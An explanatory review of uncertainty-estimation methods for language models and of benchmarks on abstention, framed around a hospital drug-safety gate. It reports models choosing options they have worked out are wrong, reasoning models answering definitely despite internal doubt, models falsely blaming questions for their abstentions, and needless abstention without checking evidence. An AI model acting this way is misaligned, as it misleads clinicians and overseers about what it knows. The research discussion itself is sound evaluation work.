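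For the drug gate, the dangerous case is "Lack knowledge, but I suggest", where the model strongly favours SAFE on little evidence. EU alone would flag this case. But to score a whole answer, Ma and colleagues define each token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU) and average the least reliable tokens. Reliability is 5 for logits of 2 and 2, and 13 for logits of 6 and 1. They classify low AU with high EU as reliable because, they argue, the model can still identify an appropriate answer. A hospital that used this combined score would therefore lose much of the warning that EU alone would give.

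The two uncertainties are also not fully separate, because raising both logits by the same amount changes AU. Logits of 26 and 21 have the same gap as 6 and 1, so softmax again gives 0.993, but AU rises from 0.35 to 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two tokens. LogTokU uses the logits themselves as evidence, not their exponentials, so the two tokens get nearly equal shares of 26/47 and 21/47. A model that strongly prefers one token when both logits are high would therefore appear to have more than one good answer.

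Ma and colleagues tested the combined score, LogTokU, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On six Llama models, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80, which was 0.024 to 0.075 higher than the best alternative, the entropy of the token probabilities. This test counted an answer as right if it was similar enough to a reference answer according to BLEURT, an automatic measure. When a language model judged correctness instead, LogTokU's AUROC fell to between 0.57 and 0.66, and its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0 to 0.043.

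The result also depends on how many tokens are averaged. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, LogTokU scored 0.80 with the 25 least reliable tokens of each answer, compared with 0.73 for entropy. With all tokens, LogTokU scored 0.691 and entropy scored 0.688.

A second experiment used EU alone. The models labelled the emotions in tweets, always giving one label and adding a second if EU was low. A correct second label earned a point, and a wrong one could lose the point already earned. Using EU to decide when to add a label beat the best alternative on all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 points. This is better evidence that EU can indicate when a model has more than one good answer, but it does not show whether EU can detect that a model has no good answer.

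### Semantic entropy and its blind spot

Many systems look for missing knowledge by asking the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), measures disagreement in meaning between the answers. The software samples several answers and uses a second model to group those that mean the same. It adds up the probability of each group and computes

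$$H = -\sum_{k} p(C_k)\,\log p(C_k)$$

where p(C_k) is the share of group k. Suppose that a model answers the drug question five times, with three answers meaning "safe" and two meaning "unsafe". If all five are equally probable, H is 0.67. If all five mean "safe", in whatever words, there is one group with a share of 1, and H is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

Semantic entropy is zero when every sampled answer has the same meaning, whether that answer is right or wrong, so it cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

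Results for semantic entropy vary a good deal in other studies. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.70 on medical questions, compared with 0.62 for a score based on the probability of the whole answer. In *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors of false answers under one protocol, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering. Perplexity, which uses only the average log-probability of the tokens in one answer, beat it there by 5 to 13 points on all four models.

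### Semantic Energy

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sampling and grouping but replaces the probabilities with logits. It draws on methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, especially *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang, Owens and Li, 2020). That paper scores an input by its energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Inputs like those in a classifier's training data tend to have higher logits, and therefore lower energy, than unfamiliar ones.

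Semantic Energy uses only the logit of each token that the model actually wrote. For a group C of answers with the same meaning, out of n sampled answers, the uncertainty is

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where T_i is the number of tokens in answer i and z_{i,t} is the logit of its token t. Lower values mean more confidence. If the model answers "safe" five times in one token, with a logit of 12 each time, U is −12. With a logit of 2 it is −2. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases. If only three of the five answers are "safe", with a logit of 12, U is −7.2, so the measure combines agreement between samples with the size of the logits.

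The tests used Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on English trivia questions from TriviaQA and on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table cover only questions where every sampled answer had the same meaning. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on those questions.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic Energy, all | Semantic Energy, one meaning | Wrong answers, one meaning |
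|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14% |

The gain over all questions is 2.8 to 5.9 points. On the questions with one meaning, Semantic Energy improves a useless score only to a weak one, and even its best result, 0.667, is far too weak for a safety gate. Of every 1,000 such questions in Chinese SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B answers 558 correctly and 442 incorrectly. Ma, Pan and colleagues found that the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers also accepts 80% of the incorrect ones. A gate with this threshold would release 530 correct answers and 355 incorrect ones, so 40% of the released answers would be wrong, compared with 44% without a filter.

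The hospital needs an error rate of about 1%. A stricter threshold would reduce the errors, but if the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a gate with an AUROC of 0.667 could reach that rate only by releasing fewer than one answer in a billion. Real scores needn't follow such curves, but the calculation shows how far an AUROC of 0.667 is from what the hospital needs.

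The experiment also lacks a comparison that it needs. A token's logit equals its log-probability plus a term that all tokens at that position share:

$$z_i = \log p_i + \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}\right)$$

Semantic entropy normalises over the sampled answers, so it discards the token probabilities whenever all the answers agree. Semantic Energy may have improved on it only by using those probabilities again, in which case the shared term that softmax removes contributed nothing. Putting log-probabilities into the same formula would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison, and its only outside baseline is semantic entropy. The comparison matters more because perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities, did well in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

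### Does training give the level a meaning?

The main objection to both methods is that training never directly sets the common level of the logits. For a token whose correct continuation is token k, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of k:

$$L = -z_k + \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}\right)$$

Its slope with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \ \text{ for } j \neq k$$

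The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits add up to the sum of all the probabilities minus 1, which is zero. Suppose SAFE has a probability of 0.6, UNSAFE 0.3 and everything else 0.1, and that SAFE is correct. A training step raises the logit for SAFE by 0.4 units and lowers the others by 0.3 and 0.1. This widens the gaps between SAFE and the others but leaves the sum of the logits unchanged. *Weak-Driven Learning* adds that the loss also has no curvature when all the logits shift equally, so it does not correct a drift in their overall level.

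In a real network, training can still change the average logit as a side effect, because it adjusts weights that many questions share. The average logit is the product of the average row of the last layer and the model's internal state. If that layer shares no weights with the rest of the model, plain gradient descent on the loss leaves the average row unchanged but alters the internal state. The average logit could then happen to track familiarity, but minimising the loss does not require it to.

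Rounding can also move the average logit. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that in standard software, once the correct token's lead is large enough, the slope of the loss for that token's logit rounds to zero while the slopes for the others stay positive. The slopes then no longer cancel, so training pushes the other logits down with no matching push upwards. This happens where the model is already most confident and doesn't depend on how much evidence the model has seen.

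Ma and colleagues offer two replies. The first is a theorem that each training step increases the sum of the K largest logits, which would mean that evidence accumulates. In the example above with K = 2, the logit for SAFE rises by 0.4 and the logit for UNSAFE falls by 0.3, so their sum grows by 0.1. This increase equals the combined probability of all other tokens, whose logits fall by 0.1 in total. The proof assumes that the correct token is already among the top K and that training can adjust each logit separately.

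Even if these assumptions hold, the top logits rise relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and softmax over the vocabulary preserves that gap. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that normalisation destroys the evidence. Ma and colleagues do not report running LogTokU after subtracting the average logit from every logit. If the method worked equally well on those values, the useful signal would already be in the probabilities.

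In their second reply, they rewrite cross-entropy as the loss of an evidential network plus a term that penalises changes in the size of the logits. Logits of 20 and 18 produce the same probabilities as logits of 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12), but they argue that the penalty makes the size matter during training. However, the rewritten loss is algebraically equal to the original, so a change in one term cancels any penalty in another, and the slopes still sum to zero.

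Ma, Pan and colleagues concede much of the objection. They write that cross-entropy does not fix the scale of the logits, so logits are not strictly equivalent to energy. Logits behave like energy, in their view, only because of how engineers initialise and regularise a network, and a model that represented its own ignorance precisely might need a different training loss. (Strictly, the loss ignores a constant added to every logit, while doubling every logit does change it.)

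Evidential deep learning replaces the training loss, as in Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir's networks. Nemani and colleagues' compressed models also learn their Dirichlet totals, from how much a set of predictions varies. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that even losses that act on the total give a network no incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Shen, Ryu and colleagues conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that these networks can do well at practical tasks despite measuring uncertainty poorly. They interpret the networks as energy-based detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector would still be useful to a hospital, but its scores would not measure the amount of evidence. LogTokU has a weaker basis than the networks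 these papers criticise, because it reads totals from models that were never trained with an evidential loss.

### Tests by other researchers

The most direct independent comparison testing whether the level of the logits carries information is *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The researchers gave seven open models the background and research question of 1,323 scientific papers. For each paper, they scored the real hypothesis and 15 incorrect ones by the average log-probability of the tokens and by their average raw logit. The two scores differ only by the shared term that softmax removes.

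Averaged over all seven models, log-probability ranked the real hypothesis first for 33.1% of papers and raw logits did so for 32.8%, compared with about 6% for guessing. The results varied widely between models.

| Model | Log-probability | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% |
| Phi-4 | 32.7% | 24.6% |
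| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% |

Rajwal and colleagues conjecture that Gemma 2 does badly because it caps its final logits, which compresses the values used for the raw score. They warn that the 53.1% figure is from the best of 14 combinations, which they picked after seeing the results. All seven models ranked the real hypothesis first for 167 papers when scored by log-probability, but for only 3 when scored by raw logits. Gemma 2's poor result explains only part of that drop, since it still ranked the real hypothesis first for about 179 papers.

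The shared term contains some signal, because it helped three of the models considerably. But its effect changes sign from one model to another, so a hospital could not reuse a raw-logit threshold on a new model, or even assume that higher logits are better. The experiment ranks texts that answer the same question and doesn't test whether raw logits drop when a model knows nothing about the subject. The published hypotheses may also have been better written than the incorrect ones.

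Other tests provide little evidence about the overall level of the logits. *UT-ACA* (2026) tried to detect uncertain tokens in Llama 3.1 8B from the spread of the ten largest logits and reached a mean accuracy of 57%, compared with 71% for a trained detector that also used the model's hidden states. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change this spread, so the spread contains only information that is also in the probabilities. None of the 16 detectors in Li and colleagues' benchmark scores raw logits.

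Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested LogTokU again on newer models in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, though this paper shares authors with the original LogTokU paper. On Qwen3-32B, LogTokU scored 0.660 on TruthfulQA and 0.645 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.659 and 0.647 for entropy. LogTokU had a clear lead only on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.752 against 0.666.

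*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), which uses LogTokU as a baseline, suggests that such a lead could come from how LogTokU handles punctuation. Probability-based methods often treat punctuation as uncertain because many tokens could replace a comma. LogTokU corrects for this, which helps in long answers but does little for a gate whose answer is one word.

### What commercial interfaces return

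A hospital that buys access to a model usually cannot run either method. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes that commercial interfaces typically return log-probabilities and not logits. Rajwal and colleagues could not apply their scores to GPT-5 because its token-level logits were not available to them through Microsoft's Azure service. Some reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer, do not return log-probabilities either. Access varies by provider and model, so the hospital would have to check the exact model it intends to use and check again after each upgrade.

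Softmax removes any constant shared by all the logits, and log-probabilities can't be used to recover it. Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary are still enough to calculate how far each logit is from the average. If an interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, these differences can't be calculated, because the average includes the tokens left out.

### Borrowing another model's logits

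Cui and colleagues try to get around closed interfaces with a small proxy model. They collect answers from the closed model, ten for each of about 100 prompts, and train Llama 3 3B to imitate them. A second network learns to tell the imitations from the originals, and training continues until it no longer can. To check a new answer from the closed model, the software feeds the question and answer to the proxy, then applies LogTokU to the proxy's logits for each token.

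For answers by GPT-4, the method had an AUROC of 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on TriviaQA. The best alternatives that needed only GPT-4's text scored 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58 respectively. The TruthfulQA figure again relies on BLEURT scores to classify answers as right or wrong, and this metric favoured LogTokU in the original paper.

However, the proxy's logits are not estimates of GPT-4's logits. The same small model scored 0.778 on TruthfulQA before any training on GPT-4's answers, and training raised this only to 0.808. Most of the signal therefore came from how well GPT-4's answer matched an unrelated model's predictions.

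Cui and colleagues also tested the method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose logits they could read. LogTokU scored 0.72 on TruthfulQA with the model's own logits and 0.80 with the proxy's. Cui and colleagues suggest that large models are overconfident and that small models' confidence better reflects their limits. An 8-billion-parameter proxy did slightly worse than the 3-billion one, which fits that explanation. On Qwen3-32B, the proxy's logits scored higher on TruthfulQA, but the model's own logits scored higher on TriviaQA.

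In the drug gate, the proxy would provide a second check, limited by gaps in its own training data. If GPT-4 answered SAFE for a newly approved drug, low logits from the proxy could be a useful warning, since neither model may have been trained on text about it. But the proxy's logits would probably also be low for an older, rarely used drug that GPT-4 handled well and the 3-billion-parameter proxy did not. The proxy could also miss an error that both models had learned from similar text.

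## Experiments in which no listed answer is right

A common experiment starts with a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly. The researcher deletes the right option, allows the reply ABSTAIN and asks again. Every remaining option is wrong, so a model that picks one makes an avoidable error. Anyone can count how often the model abstains without access to its raw scores, which few hospitals can read.

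A model may pick a wrong option because it cannot answer the question and mistakes that option for the right one, or because it can answer the question but still fails to reject the list. Researchers can separate these causes by counting only the questions that the model reliably solved when the right option was present. The first cause is unlikely on those questions.

### Deleting the right answer

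Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ran this experiment with nine models on the ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used exam benchmark MMLU. Deleting the marked answer can leave another correct answer in the list. One question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and without the marked answer, 1:04, the list still contains 15:60. Kim and Jung dropped 72 questions with a possible second correct answer and 47 with apparent labelling errors, which left 1,118.

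The prompt included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct, a scoring rule (4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for ABSTAIN), and a request for written reasoning before the final answer. A question counted as reliably solved if the model got it right in all three runs with the right option present.

| Model | Accuracy with the right option | Wrong option chosen, all questions | Wrong option chosen, reliably solved |
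|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |

The last two columns are close together, so lack of knowledge explains few of the errors. GPT-5's rates correspond to about 110 wrong picks on the 1,080 questions it reliably solved and about 19 on the other 38, though that is about half of the 38. Counting only solved questions isolates the failure to reject a list, but it leaves out the questions most like one about an unfamiliar drug pair.

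Small differences between models mean little here, because each model has its own set of solved questions, and Kim and Jung ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort but Claude Sonnet 5 at medium. Qwen3-8B gave a complete and readable reply to only 77% of the altered questions, so its low error rate covers only that 77%.

In two replies, GPT-5-mini worked out the right answer but still picked a wrong option. For the sum of an infinite series, it correctly calculated about 1.582, but the list omitted the right option, 1.581, so it chose 1.618 as the closest. On a question about graphs, it correctly found the answer 3, noted that 3 was not listed, and chose 6, the answer to a related and better-known problem, explaining that 6 must be the intended answer. This might be sensible for a student who suspects a misprint in an exam, but it would be dangerous on a hospital form that lists several doses and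 omits the right one.

Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is on the list. On 340 MMLU questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time overall and 42.2% of the time on questions it had reliably solved. Qwen3-8B's rates were 40.3% and 32.7%. Kim and Jung don't treat this as a controlled comparison, because they tested only two models and these questions had only three wrong options left instead of nine.

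Unlike all of these tests, the drug gate always lists a right answer, because every drug pair is either SAFE or UNSAFE. To reject a list of wrong answers, a model needs enough information to rule out each one. When it lacks support, it has nothing to compare the list with. A model could therefore abstain on all of Kim and Jung's altered questions and still answer SAFE for a drug it has no information about.

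### Instructions, penalties and written reasoning

Kim and Jung tested six models with different instructions, and the wording had a large effect. The table gives the share of wrong picks on reliably solved questions for three of the models.

| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
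| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

Telling the models to abstain if unsure helped little and sometimes made things worse. This may be because a model that has just solved the problem has no reason to be unsure. The instruction that worked stated the actual reason for abstaining. A drug gate's prompt should therefore probably define UNKNOWN as "you have no evidence about this combination" rather than just "you are unsure", though nobody has shown that the result applies to drug gates.

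Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.5 points to 2 changed the rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. Varying the penalty is a good way to test whether a model takes it into account when uncertain, but a model that is certain every option is wrong should abstain at any of these penalties. The small change does suggest that the wrong picks were not calculated gambles, since a higher penalty should have made those less frequent.

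Written reasoning mattered much more for some models than for others. When Kim and Jung asked for the answer alone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's wrong picks on solved questions rose from 13.6% to 69.5%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 27.6% to 58.4%. GPT-5-mini's barely changed, from 12.8% to 13.4%. A gate that requires a one-word reply is closer to the answer-only condition, so a hospital should measure abstention with the reply format it will use.

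### Two wrong options and no way out

In an earlier experiment, *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and no option to abstain, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. They told the models to reply only with A or B, but counted a response as a success if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum.

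GPT-4o got every sum right when one of the two options was correct. When both were wrong, it almost always picked one, even after a warning that the answer might not be listed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided both wrong options 99% of the time with the warning and 0.1% of the time without it. Góral and colleagues also replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku consistently picked one of the nouns, while Llama 3.1 405B always refused.

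These models could add, so their failures came from obeying the instruction. Some people do the same. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and 3 with no right option. The volunteers answered an average of 26.5 ordinary questions correctly, but 14 of them got all of the other three wrong.

Training for helpfulness might explain this obedience, but the evidence is mixed. Without any warning, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, succeeded 99% of the time, while the version trained on human preferences succeeded 16%. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the rate fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after preference training. The scoring may also overstate base models' success, because a model that ignores the instruction and writes the sum gets full credit.

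The experiment tests whether a model will break a rule to avoid a false answer. An output mask that permits only SAFE and UNSAFE would prevent the model from breaking the rule. Kim and Jung's version is closer to a well-designed gate because it permits ABSTAIN as a reply, but models still failed to use it.

### Missing answers and missing evidence

Experiments with images more clearly separate a list that lacks the right answer from a lack of evidence. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) asked models to match photographs of birds with written descriptions. They removed the right description and made "None of the above" one of four options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 3.2% of the time and InternVL 2.5-8B 17.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On easy questions about dogs, where the wrong options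 came from unrelated subjects, both models chose it almost every time.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues then put the right description back and blurred the photographs, which left both models little basis for an answer. With four descriptions to choose from, Qwen's accuracy fell to 35.7% and InternVL's to 32.1%, not far above chance. When "None of the above" was a fifth option, InternVL chose it for 85 to 97% of blurred images and Qwen for only 5 to 10%.

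InternVL therefore usually abstained when it could not see the bird but rarely when the list was wrong. The first ability matters more to the drug gate, and a test that only deletes right answers would have missed it. (Strictly, "None of the above" is false for the blurred photographs, because the right description is on the list. The models had no option that meant "I can't tell".)

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable text questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some omit a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog. The models answered in free text, and another language model judged whether each answer was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

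Results for the leading models ranged from near-perfect abstention on a set of questions with no known answer to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did about as well as the 8-billion version, but Góral and colleagues found that larger Llama models were better at rejecting both options when an addition question offered only two wrong sums. Scale may improve a model's ability to reject a list of wrong answers more than its ability to detect missing information.

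Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two models with extra training for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from. The reasoning models often gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable without reporting it. The main comparison in *AbstentionBench* used GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models of that period, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

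Kim and Jung did not test the newest models either, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Two other benchmarks include some of these models, but their results conflict. *EarthRecord* (2026), a set of questions about satellite images, has 12 questions that cannot be answered from the evidence given. Each model was run three times on these questions. GPT-6 Astra abstained 36 times out of 36, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 35 times, and Gemini 3 Flash only 5 times. Twelve questions are too few to establish a failure rate near the 1% that the drug gate requires, but the best scores leave little room for improvement on this test.

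*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports much weaker results for eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions when the right answer was present, and its increase was smaller than Fable 5.1's 10.8 points, so it must have picked a wrong option at least 89% of the time when the right answer was missing.

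### Abstaining when there is an answer

In the Arctic results, models also made the opposite error of abstaining when the right answer was on the list. GPT-6 Astra did so on 63.0% of such questions, and the Claude models on 36.1 to 48.5%. Some of these abstentions may have been sensible, since the questions were specialised. But if a model abstains at nearly the same rate whether or not the right answer is listed, its abstention is only weak evidence that the answer is missing.

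*EarthRecord* shows the cause of many unnecessary abstentions more clearly. On questions that required recognising something in an image, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs, and in 95% of those abstentions it had not opened an image. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in only 4.2% of runs on these questions. It also did well on the questions with insufficient evidence, so a model can abstain when it should without abstaining too often. A drug gate that let the model look up records would have to check whether the model had done so before it answered UNKNOWN.

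Offering an "Unknown" option sometimes causes a model to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, by Ling, Liu and colleagues, reports this effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on formal deduction. Across three models and two sets of logic questions, all with a definite answer, adding the option led the models to choose it 34.5% of the time and lowered accuracy by 19.8 points.

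To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues took the questions on which a model had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and ran them again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If each question is either one the model knows or one it guesses, and α is the share it knows, then

$$0.66 = \alpha + \frac{1 - \alpha}{2}, \qquad \alpha = 2 \times 0.66 - 1 = 0.32$$

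By this calculation, about a third of the abstentions were on questions the models could answer without guessing. Accuracy ranged from 52.5%, no better than guessing, for GPT-5.4-nano on one set to 83.4% in the best case.

The reruns show that the models had some information, but they don't show that abstaining was a mistake. A model that leaned slightly towards the right answer on every question, without knowing any of the answers, could also get 66% right. If the drug gate had a 66% chance of being right about a pair, it should escalate the order. Many of these abstentions would be the right decision for a gate with a threshold of 0.99, even though Ling and colleagues call them a bias rather than an inability.

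Their self-diagnosis test gives stronger evidence of a fault. They asked the models to say why they had abstained: either the model was unable to solve the question, or the question was objectively unanswerable. The models blamed the question at least 94.6% of the time, even though every question had an answer. This explanation is false whether or not abstaining was prudent. In the drug gate, it could lead a pharmacist to believe that no evidence exists about a pair when the model had merely failed to work out the answer. (The test was itself a forced choice between two explanations, so it can't show what the models would have written freely.)

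The models' choice of "Unknown" was still informative. On logic questions where it was the correct answer, they chose it 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% on the answerable ones. As a yes-or-no detector of unanswerable questions, this choice has an AUROC of about 0.75. It would catch most unanswerable questions, but it would also cause many unnecessary escalations at the hospital.

### Choices without probabilities

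Nearly all of these experiments record only which answer the model chose. When a model answers SAFE, they count the same failure whether UNKNOWN was nearly as probable or had almost no probability, although a gate with a threshold on SAFE would escalate the order in the first case. Kim and Jung's 10.2% for GPT-5 could therefore overstate the errors that would pass such a gate. But GPT-5 may have given ABSTAIN almost no probability in the cases it got wrong, and then a threshold would not help.

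Góral and colleagues measured probabilities for two models on their easiest sums. Warning that the right answer might be missing should make a model less confident in A or B. It did for GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4o became more confident in its responses, by up to 0.4 in log-probability, which multiplies the probability by about 1.5.

Ling and colleagues measured the probability of "Unknown" in the instruction-trained version of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. Listing the word as an option raised its log-probability by 11.7 on average, a factor of about 120,000. They then compared two groups of questions. In the first, the model chose "Unknown" when it was listed but gave the right answer when it was not. In the second, the model answered wrongly. The log-probability of "Unknown" differed between the groups by only 1.0, a factor of 2.7. In this model, the probability of "Unknown" depended far more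 on whether the prompt listed the word than on whether the model could answer the question.

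## Experiments that state the cost of a wrong answer

Kim and Jung told models how many points a wrong answer would lose, but they focused on questions the models could already solve, where the size of the penalty should make no difference. When a model could plausibly be wrong, the penalty determines how likely its answer must be to be correct before answering is worth the risk. A safety gate therefore needs a model that abstains more as the penalty for errors increases.

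### Why guessing scores well

Most tests of language models penalise a wrong answer no more than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse the usual grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is 1/365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked use this kind of grading. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that guessing persists, even after training meant to reduce false answers, because developers choose models and training methods by these scores.

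The argument shows which behaviour scores best, but not how much of models' guessing is due to scoring. Kalai and colleagues also describe a cause that comes before any grading. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that a newly pretrained model's error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. This bound doesn't apply directly to drug interactions, which follow some patterns, but a pair of drugs that only one article mentions poses a similar problem.

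OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The last column below shows the average score per question after subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 |

Accuracy alone slightly favors o4-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With the penalty, o4-mini scores far worse, and both models score below 0, which is what a model that never answered would score.

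Newer models can be highly accurate and still rarely abstain. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of questions right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis. No model had scored higher on accuracy at the time, but when GPT-5.5 lacked the knowledge to answer, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate applies to the 43% of questions it did not get right, it was wrong on about 38% of all questions and abstained on about 5%. Any penalty above 1.5 points per wrong answer would then put it below a model that never answers. These figures are second-hand, so a hospital should check them against the benchmark's own results.

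### The threshold that a penalty implies

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is at least zero:

$$p - L(1-p) \geq 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \geq \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 10 gives 0.909, and a penalty of 100 gives 0.990. In the drug gate, releasing a safe order saves the 1 point deducted for a pharmacist's check, and releasing an unsafe one loses 99 points more than the check. L is therefore 99 and the threshold is 0.99, as in the three-action rule.

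The prompt can also give the threshold t directly, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with partial credit for abstaining. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so both versions reward the same decisions.

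A developer can then check whether a model follows the rule by comparing its accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. In a case study, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises the results. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a model that never answers.

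### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

In a larger test, called RiskEval, models barely responded to the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced the test in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and ran it on models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). The stated penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, which moved the threshold from 0.09 to 0.99.

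Abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, and models still answered almost every question at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence also stayed nearly the same. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

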